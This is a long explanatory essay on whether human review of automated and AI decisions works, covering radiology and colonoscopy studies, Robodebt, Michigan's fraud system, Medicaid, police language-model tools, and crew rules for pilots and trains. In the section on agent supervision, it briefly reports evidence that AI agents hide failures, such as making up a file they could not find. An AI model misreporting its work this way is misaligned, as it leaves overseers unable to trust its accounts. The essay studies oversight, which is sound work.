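The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and the researchers calculated that someone who combined its estimates perfectly with a radiologist's would score 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took 4 percent longer. The clinical history reduced their error by 4 percent.

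The flat average concealed gains and losses. Seeing the AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who reasons perfectly cannot do worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the two opinions badly. To find out how, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

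$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{weight of the AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that she did not already have. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion ($b < d$), and they treated its evidence as entirely new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

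Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the odds of an abnormality are 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The AI's estimate would triple the odds if it were independent evidence, but it rests mostly on the same shadow, so it should raise them by only a fifth, to 3.6 to 1, or 78 percent. If she treats it as independent evidence at half weight ($b = 0.5$), she multiplies the odds by $\sqrt{3}$ and arrives at 84 percent, becoming overconfident despite discounting the AI's estimate. Now suppose the AI picks up something she missed that should cut her odds to a ninth, from 75 percent to 25. At half weight she cuts them only to a third and arrives at 50 percent, which is too high.

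Agarwal and his co-authors show that the first mistake alone could never make the AI's help harmful, because a person who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but that the second mistake can. Given both mistakes, they calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should be handled that last way.

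*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people underweight AI advice, both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes the underweighting in its fact-checking experiment mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people.

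Skitka's students, who were busy with a joystick and received instructions from their aid, followed it too readily. The radiologists examined every image and formed their own view, and they discounted their aid. Neither group was good at the skill a reviewer needs most, which is recognising the particular cases in which the machine is wrong.

The experiment used one AI system, now several years old, and the radiologists had only a short introduction to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Each radiologist's monthly volume of scans nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality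 did not change.

This is good news for the hospital, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists were catching the AI's errors. They may have learned that its warnings were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Mortality is an imprecise measure, since missed clots aren't always fatal and patients die of other causes. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless the two groups saw very different patients, at least one was making many mistakes.

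### What happens to the reviewer's skill

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors over time. To notice that an answer is wrong, a person usually needs her own expectation to compare it with. A loan officer who stops handling applications gets out of practice, and her idea of a normal file increasingly comes from the files the program has approved. She may then miss the same problems the program misses, which would make her a less independent check even if she is as attentive as ever.

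The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

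Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed to the drop. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but three months on either side is a short period. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors.

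A Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they had the AI and 27.2 percent after it was taken away. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's rate after the AI was taken away differed significantly from its rate before.

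The findings of both studies may be correct. The Polish doctors were using the AI in other procedures during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a smaller loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. The studies make a loss of skill plausible among people who keep using a machine, but they don't establish how large the loss is or how quickly the skill returns.

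Losing a skill isn't always a problem. If the machine is better and rarely fails, doctors might spend the time learning something else, as most people did when calculators replaced long division. But an organisation that makes this argument can't also present doctors who have lost the skill as the safeguard against the machine's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues expect similar problems with AI agents, including beginners who never acquire the skill because they learn the job by supervising an agent. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can hide failures, for example by making up a file they could not find, and recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of what it did. Their position paper draws heavily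 on research into older kinds of automation, so the size of these effects among people who supervise agents is still uncertain.

### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers sometimes improve on the machine, as the bird experiment showed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four requirements that Sterz and others proposed for effective oversight. A reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a mistake, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly.

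Reviewers need enough time to check the machine's work. Faas and colleagues gave people with expertise in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade incorrectly. A manager who can't give reviewers more time can at least tell them which cases to check first.

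Independent information may matter more to reviewers than time. The radiologists did better when they had the clinical history, which the AI had never seen, but on average they did no better with help from an AI that had analyzed the same X-ray. At the bank, an officer who telephones the applicant's employer can catch a forgery that the program missed, while one who rereads the same scanned pay slip may miss it too. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using, even if the AI is then less accurate on its own than it could be.

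A reviewer can also keep her judgment independent by recording it before she sees the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. It takes longer, since she has to do at least part of the task herself, and they note that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. This method would suit a few important decisions better than many routine ones.

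A reviewer must also be free to reject the machine's output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Formal power may not be enough. A loan officer with a target of 100 approvals a day may be allowed to refuse a loan, but she falls further behind each time she has to justify a refusal. Mitchell and colleagues therefore advise against productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and against choosing reviewers who benefit when the output is approved.

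Reviewers need feedback to learn when to trust a program, and feedback is the condition that ordinary work most often lacks. The bank will eventually learn which approved loans went bad, but it seldom learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so an officer who wrongly upholds refusals may never find out. The radiologists' results suggest that a general description of a machine's accuracy is a poor substitute for feedback. Before they started, they had read about how their AI compared with radiologists and had looked at 50 examples of its output.

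### A reviewer added for reassurance

The evidence doesn't support treating a person as a safeguard merely because she has the final say. If the bank has an officer review the program's decisions with the same information as the program, little time and no feedback, she will probably catch some of its mistakes, but she will also overturn some of its correct decisions. If the program is better at the task than she is, overall results may well get worse. Adding a second officer may not help, judging by Skitka's study of pairs of students. An officer's presence may also persuade managers and customers that somebody is catching the errors, which makes it easier to put off improving the program.

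Even a poor reviewer can be worth having if the mistakes she catches would be disastrous and her needless refusals do little harm. Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, but even that might justify a few seconds' delay for each command. This argument depends on a measured catch rate, and it would not justify letting the other six through if a better check were available. A bank may also want an officer for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving refused applicants someone to talk to, but then it should say so and not count her as protection against errors.

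The bank can measure how often its officer catches the program's mistakes by mixing files with known mistakes into her work. The planted mistakes should be about as rare as real ones, because people catch a larger share when mistakes are common. If the program errs on 1 file in 100, the bank could plant one bad file among every 100 she checks. After 10,000 files she would have seen 100 planted mistakes, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. At five minutes a file, the planted ones would take her about eight hours. A colleague would also have to recheck a sample of the decisions she overturned, because an officer who overturned every decision would catch every planted mistake.

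## How has the argument been used in public services?

Governments have argued for automating the work of benefits offices mostly on grounds of cost, which they often express as staff time. A bank that wrongly refuses too many loans loses customers to other banks, but people whose cases a benefits office gets wrong have nowhere else to go, so the expenses its managers notice are mainly salaries and the benefits themselves.

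### Britain's rule on staff time

In March 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that British officials should not spend substantive time on any task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI 'mantra' to drive UK government 'digitalisation'* (2025). Speed is attractive here because it frees staff. Most official letters can wait a day, so the work is not urgent in the way it is for a diving pilot. The rule therefore rests on cost, with a condition about quality, and does not depend on fatigue.

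Horton (2025), in *Keir Starmer presses home AI plans for government*, quotes Starmer as promising "up to £45 billion worth of savings and productivity benefits". Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, trace the figure to a government review that estimated the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, with AI automation as a central means. But according to TechRadar's *UK PM says AI should soon replace civil servants*, Starmer was to present the sum as available before any AI was introduced. If much of it would come from replacing phone calls and paper forms, it is weak evidence for handing judgement to AI. In a press release about the review, the UK government complained that a tax authority takes 100,000 calls a day, a number that a better website might reduce.

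"Productivity benefits" also do not necessarily save money. A teacher who plans lessons faster may teach better or go home earlier, but the Treasury saves nothing unless schools employ fewer teachers. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) estimates that central government handles about 143 million complex, repetitive transactions a year, of which 84 percent are highly automatable, and that saving an average of one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work. At an assumed £50,000 per person-year, that is £60 million, little more than a thousandth of £45 billion. If officials spent one extra minute checking each transaction, they would use up the whole saving.

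Some plans involve spending less on staff. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* connects that estimate with a plan to cut the civil service's operating costs by 15 percent by the end of the decade. In the same modelling, the share of routine work among senior civil servants was zero.

Starmer's rule does not mention human review, though its word "substantive" may leave room for a quick check. Nobody has defined how long a check can take before it becomes substantive. In its AI Playbook, published a month earlier, the government asks officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. In its later digital roadmap, it calls AI potentially its "most powerful lever" and warns that careless design could create new barriers for people who are already disadvantaged.

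### The American memorandum

The American equivalent deals more with review. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. OMB told agencies to remove barriers to using AI, and gave better services, greater efficiency and lower costs as its reasons. Again, the argument does not rely on deadlines or tired officials.

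OMB set conditions on agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A system that decides who receives a benefit would normally qualify. Agencies must test such a system, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who use it and arrange suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people harmed by the system a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a condition in a particular case.

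M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum with similar conditions. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human. OMB dropped both requirements. Losing the notice requirement may matter more, since an appeal is of little use to someone who does not know what to appeal against. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which sets terms for buying language models and focuses more on their accuracy and political neutrality than on human review.

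### What Robodebt removed

Australia took the cost argument much further with "Robodebt", the popular name for a scheme in which the Department of Human Services demanded repayment of welfare benefits based on an automated comparison of records. A Royal Commission, the country's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

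The department had long compared the earnings people on benefits declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, since it did not prove an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If the difference remained, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way, choosing those most likely to show a large overpayment.

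The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes the internal papers in which officials proposed to change this. According to an e-mail from November 2014, there were mismatches for 260,000 people in a single year, but capacity for only about 30,000 investigations. A brief for ministers called the existing process "manual staff intensive" and described working out income fortnight by fortnight as cumbersome. Under the proposal, the tax office's figure would stand unless the recipient went online and showed that it was wrong. The department could then deal with 866,857 old mismatches, which would have taken its officers 43 years at 20,000 a year. It expected gross savings of A\$1.2 billion.

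Almost all of that sum was money that officials expected to recover, about A\$1,400 for each mismatch, rather than wages. Relying on officers limited how much could be recovered, because paying them to investigate every file cost too much. The Royal Commission thought the forecast ignored that a mismatch might have an innocent explanation, and that officers had already examined the most promising files for each year and so had probably found most of the money.

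### How averaging made a debt

Australian law bases benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but employers had reported income to the tax office only for the year, or for a period of employment whose dates might be imprecise. The system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students.

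Suppose a student earns A\$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A\$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A\$100. She truthfully declares no earnings while on benefits. The system divides her annual earnings of A\$13,000 by 26 fortnights.

| For each fortnight on benefits | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
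|---|---|---|
| Income | A\$0 | A\$500 |
| Benefit due | A\$500 | A\$300 |
| Benefit paid | A\$500 | A\$500 |
| Overpayment | A\$0 | A\$200 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A\$0 | A\$2,600 |

With the scheme's 10 percent penalty, the department would demand A\$2,860 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging can also understate what a dishonest claimant owes. If she had claimed the full benefit all year and hidden her wages, she would owe A\$5,850, but the system would calculate A\$5,200.

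The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of the debts that officials calculated by averaging differed from the manual result, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. According to another internal paper, averaging increased debts by 13 percent.

Having a person approve each debt would not have been enough if they only checked the arithmetic. The arithmetic was correct, since A\$13,000 divided by 26 is A\$500. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff did the work that software would later do, and they relied on the same tax data when recipients did not reply. The old investigations had protected people because officers found out which fortnights they had worked.

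### Twenty thousand notices a week

The last trial of the online system involved about 1,000 people. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of cases its officers had previously investigated in a year. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

Recipients now had to account for earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses, and the 2015 trials had indicated that only about 40 percent of people would make contact. If someone did not reply, the system averaged their annual income and created a debt, which could go to a debt collector. Even people who logged on and confirmed their annual income often did not know that the system would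 then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had put through the online system.

So the department had passed the investigating to the recipients, who did it unpaid and, unlike an officer, could not compel an employer to answer. The expected saving in staff did not last, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

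Defenders of automation can fairly object that Robodebt was unlawful and that officials hid this. Lawyers and policy staff in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. The Commission concluded that the admissible evidence was too weak for a prosecution.

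A dishonest department could have averaged incomes by hand, but not for hundreds of thousands of people. Without automation, the officers who telephoned employers would also have kept finding evidence that the debts were wrong. Later checks were slow. The Ombudsman accepted the department's account in 2017. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging for everyone else.

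### Refunds and settlements

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Shortly afterwards, in a case the government had settled, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A\$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A\$1.751 billion. In a 2023 transcript, the minister Bill Shorten quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A\$971 million to run, suspend and wind back. He put the net cost at A\$565 million, although the scheme was supposed to save over A\$1 billion. These figures don't include the time of the people who received the letters, or the distress that the Commission documented, including suicides.

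Compensation took longer. The government settled a class action, and in 2022 members received about A\$112 million. Their lawyers then appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement under which the government pays another A\$475 million in compensation, A\$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A\$60 million to administer the payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports the same total of A\$548.5 million. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A\$2.4 billion, so it evidently counts more than the Royal Commission did. The lawyers expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

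In its 2023 response, the government announced thousands of permanent public service jobs, which a minister described as putting "the 'human' back into human services" (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023). For automated decisions, however, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended a clear way for people to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, business rules open to outside experts, and a body to audit such systems. It did not recommend that a person approve every decision.

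### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made several of the same choices earlier. Its computer system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013 and compared claims with employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, including weeks when she was out of work and claiming benefits. It then sent her an online questionnaire, often to an account she no longer checked. If she did not answer in time, the system could issue a fraud finding against her without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

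The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement up to August 2015, and about 93 percent of them were wrong. A large share of the findings that involved staff were also wrong, so human involvement had helped but had not been enough.

The agency stopped letting the system decide alone in 2015 and refunded about \$21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for money because it had violated their right to due process, which includes notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes property. Later that year the state agreed to pay \$20 million.

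### Renewal without a form

Automation can also spare people paperwork. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has to confirm regularly that its members still qualify. Federal rules require each state to try first with data it already has or can obtain, such as recent wage records. If the data confirm that a member qualifies, the state renews her coverage and tells her. If they do not, it has to send her a form and give her time to reply before it can end her coverage.

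States resumed these checks in 2023 after a pause during the pandemic. The health research organisation KFF found that about six in ten people whose coverage was renewed did not have to fill in a form. Of the people who lost coverage, about seven in ten lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, and many of them may still have qualified. The programme therefore had much better results when people kept their coverage without having to respond than when they lost it for not responding.

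The automatic part had errors. In 2023 federal officials found that systems in about 30 states were checking whole households instead of each person. Children can qualify at higher incomes than their parents, so some were losing coverage they were entitled to. States restored coverage for nearly 500,000 people. Those errors, too, affected people the system had failed to renew automatically.

Two differences from Robodebt seem to explain the better results. First, Medicaid eligibility depends mostly on current income, which recent wage records can show, whereas an annual total could not show what someone had earned in one fortnight in 2011. Second, the state can renew coverage on the data alone but cannot end it that way, so a mistake in the automatic step usually costs taxpayers some money rather than leaving a sick person uninsured. A state that cared only about its budget might prefer the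 opposite rule, but automating easy renewals frees staff to work on the doubtful cases. This resembles the arrangement that worked best in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI decided the cases it was confident about.

### Can the police have both?

All these systems applied fixed rules. General-purpose AI built on large language models can also write the analysis that an official would have written, and Relins and Birks argue that this undermines human review. They use the example of British policing, where forces are considering such tools for drafting reports, sorting incoming reports by urgency and summarising intelligence.

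Relins and Birks argue that reviewing a narrow tool is workable because the officer and the machine do different things. A program estimates the chance that someone will reoffend, with a known error rate, and the officer weighs that estimate against circumstances the program has no information about. A language model asked to assess a case file produces the assessment itself. To find a mistake in it, the officer must either already know the right answer, in which case she did not need the tool, or work it out, which repeats the work the tool was supposed to save. Relins and Birks call it incoherent to promise both the full time saving and the full safety of human judgement. In their words, the automation is "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed".

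They add that fluent text is hard to judge. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. They also cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. They argue that reserving careful review for high-stakes uses doesn't help much, because a summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger.

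The best reply is that checking a piece of work can take much less time than producing it. The experts in *GDPval* needed about a quarter of the time. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to read a long witness statement and 30 to summarise it. An AI tool writes a summary with 15 points, each with a page reference. Looking up every reference at a minute each would expose an invented detail or a misquotation, and the officer would save 75 minutes out of 90. But to find out whether the summary left something out, she has to read the statement, and then the tool saves her at most 30 minutes.

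The dilemma is therefore real for omissions but much weaker for invented facts. In January 2026, the chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a reference to a football match that never took place. The reference appeared in material supporting a ban on visiting Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. Anyone could have checked the match in a minute, so the police could have avoided this mistake and still saved nearly all the time.

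Police forces often lack the staff to search large volumes of records, so without AI many records would not be analysed. Relins and Birks acknowledge this benefit. If a program searches 200 hours of video for a car, an officer can quickly confirm each match, and even an incomplete search may be better than none. However, Australian officials also justified Robodebt by pointing to files that nobody had time to examine. Comparing AI with doing nothing is only fair if a wrong result does little harm, for example because an officer must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

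Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where they exist, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can measure how it performs on specific police tasks. They also call for an independent regulator that can approve and suspend uses. Some outputs are easy to check, so their argument about review does not by itself require a pause for every task. A stronger reason for a pause is that forces do not know how often the tools leave out something important. A force could begin to find out by taking 200 statements from closed cases, having experienced officers list the important facts in each, and counting how many the tool's summaries omit. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model because, as Relins and Birks point out, results for one version may not hold for the next.

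## How has the argument been used in rules on pilots, train crews and drivers?

In transport, speed, fatigue and cost often support different decisions about automation. Machines already handle many of the most urgent moments. The collision-avoidance system on some airliners can fly the escape manoeuvre through the autopilot, and American railways have had to install equipment that stops a train before it hits another. Most disputes are now about people whose work is less urgent, such as a second pilot or a train conductor. Employing them costs money, but they are there partly in case a colleague is tired, ill or wrong.

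### One pilot asleep

European Union rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. On flights too long for two people, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns resting. Travel Tomorrow reports that the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. Both would be present for take-off and landing.

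The makers' reasons are cost and fatigue. Airlines could send two pilots on some flights that now need three or four, and the resting pilot could sleep in a proper rest area instead of dozing in the cockpit, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. On a 14-hour flight with two pilots always at the controls, each member of a three-pilot crew works 9 hours 20 minutes. If two pilots split 12 hours of cruise and were both at the controls for the first and last hour, each would work only 8 hours. The airline could save a salary and give its pilots more rest, but during cruise nobody would be checking the pilot who is awake.

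Pilots need more rest. The consultancy Baines Simmons surveyed 7,200 pilots in 32 countries for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8 percent had experienced at least one microsleep, a brief involuntary sleep, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The head of the consultancy warned that the answers describe pilots' experiences and do not measure safety directly, according to Antena 3's *Aproape un sfert dintre piloții europeni zboară deși sunt prea obosiți*. Tired pilots may also have been more likely to reply, which would inflate the figure.

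Both sides can use this result. Suppose a tired pilot is asleep for one minute in every 1,000. If she flies alone, nobody in the cockpit is awake for that minute. If two such pilots fall asleep independently, both are asleep for only one minute in a million. Two pilots on the same night flight are not independent, so the second adds less protection than this suggests. But even if both were asleep a hundred times as often as that, a cockpit with one pilot would have nobody awake ten times as often as a cockpit with two. Better rest would have to make the lone pilot much more alert to close that gap.

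EASA commissioned a study of the proposal from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on published research, interviews, a survey and experiments in two flight simulators. They saw three main problems.

A lone pilot may become ill without anyone noticing. In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that their colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors could not detect incapacitation as accurately as a colleague could, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired. Cabin crew could check on the pilot, but not continuously.

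People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so a pilot woken in an emergency may not respond in the time available. In the experiments, woken pilots were supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews found this rule hard to follow. In one experiment with few pilots, crews that had to end a solo period early still handled an engine fire as well as other crews did.

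Nobody can cross-check a pilot who is alone. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. This is a single case, so it does not establish how often such errors would persist. The researchers also pointed out that the lone pilot must stay strapped in for about two and a half hours, while healthy pilots use the toilet a little more than two hours apart on average.

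Rutten and her colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with a lone pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. This is a weaker conclusion than finding the idea unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, and EASA says the conclusion is based on today's cockpits. The researchers also expected little economic benefit, because they assumed that the limits on pilots' duty time would stay the same. Airlines would then still need the third pilot, and the manufacturers' cost argument depends on doing without that pilot.

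EASA had already become more cautious by January 2025, when it postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It now wants "smart cockpit" technology to be proven on flights with two pilots first. Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, replied that the idea had not been dropped, in a Politico report carried by Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*. Doctors have objected too. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) points out that the present assessment of pilots' health treats the second pilot as a main protection, so solo cruising would need a new assessment. Ries Simons also worked on the EASA project.

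### The conductor

American freight trains carried about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train and deals with problems. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) recounts how the government came to regulate crew size. In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Another appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had also tried to override state laws on crew size.

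The FRA issued the present rule in April 2024, making two-person crews the default. Smaller railways may continue one-person operations that were at least two years old, or start new ones without hazardous cargo, if they notify the agency and follow certain safety rules. The largest railways, and any railway that wants to begin carrying hazardous materials with one person, must first convince the FRA that the operation would be at least as safe as with two people.

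The agency still had no statistics comparing one-person and two-person crews. It relied on research into how engineers and conductors work together, doubts about new train-control equipment, the growing length of trains, and a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. It also relied on testimony, including a former engineer's account of a small child on the track who did not respond to the horn or bell. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time.

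Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, found this evidence too weak. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Quebec disaster, and the FRA never connected the rise in accidents to crew size. Her objection about the accident rate is strong, because the largest railways still use crews of at least two on all their main lines. The testimony shows that conductors sometimes save lives, but not how often, or whether a better barrier or camera would have saved the same people.

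The railways' main complaint was about wages. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost \$6.6 million over ten years. This covered equipment, applications and reports, but not the pay of conductors whom the railways would otherwise have removed. The majority held that the railways had given no estimate that fitted the final rule, and that they could avoid the expense by winning approval. Branch answered that a railway must keep paying a second person until it gets approval, and indefinitely if it does not.

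Her argument is stronger as economics, whatever the law requires. The rule adds wage costs only if railways would otherwise remove some conductors, and it can prevent accidents only in that same case. Estimates of its costs and benefits therefore have to make the same assumption about what railways would do without it.

Conductors might still be worth their cost. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly \$13 million. Assuming a conductor costs \$120,000 a year, employing 108 of them for a year would be worth the money if they prevented one death or an equivalent amount of other harm, but nobody has measured whether they prevent that much.

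For a lone engineer on a smaller railway, the rule requires an "alerter", which sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the engineer does nothing for a while. This addresses much of the worry about a sleeping or sick driver, because a train, unlike an airliner, can stop where it is. But a stopped freight train may be nearly three miles long and block a road crossing, and commenters described conductors who uncoupled cars to let traffic through.

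The court upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The Trump administration had defended it, and BLET, the engineers' union, thanked the administration for doing so. The railway associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. First Coast Railroad has applied to run trains with one person, and the FRA took public comments until 14 May 2026, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

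### Hours at the wheel

Lorry drivers usually work alone, so governments dealt with their fatigue by limiting their hours. The United States has done this since the 1930s. After 10 hours off, a driver there may now drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and must take a half-hour break after 8 hours of driving. The European Union normally allows 9 hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours.

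American lorry drivers once recorded their hours on paper and could easily cheat on the limits meant to prevent fatigue. Since December 2017 most American lorries have had to carry an electronic logger connected to the engine. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021) that drivers then kept to the limits on hours more often, but crashes did not fall among the firms most affected. Drivers for small firms committed more offences such as speeding, because they had the same loads to deliver in fewer hours.

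A driverless lorry needs no limit on its driving hours. At an average of 60 miles an hour, it covers a 1,400-mile route in about 23 hours. A person driving alone needs about 44, because the law requires two 10-hour rests and two short breaks. On a route like this, the machine's resistance to fatigue is mostly an economic advantage, since the goods arrive nearly a day earlier and the operator can earn money from the lorry at night. Two drivers taking turns could come close to the same time, but the operator would have to pay both.

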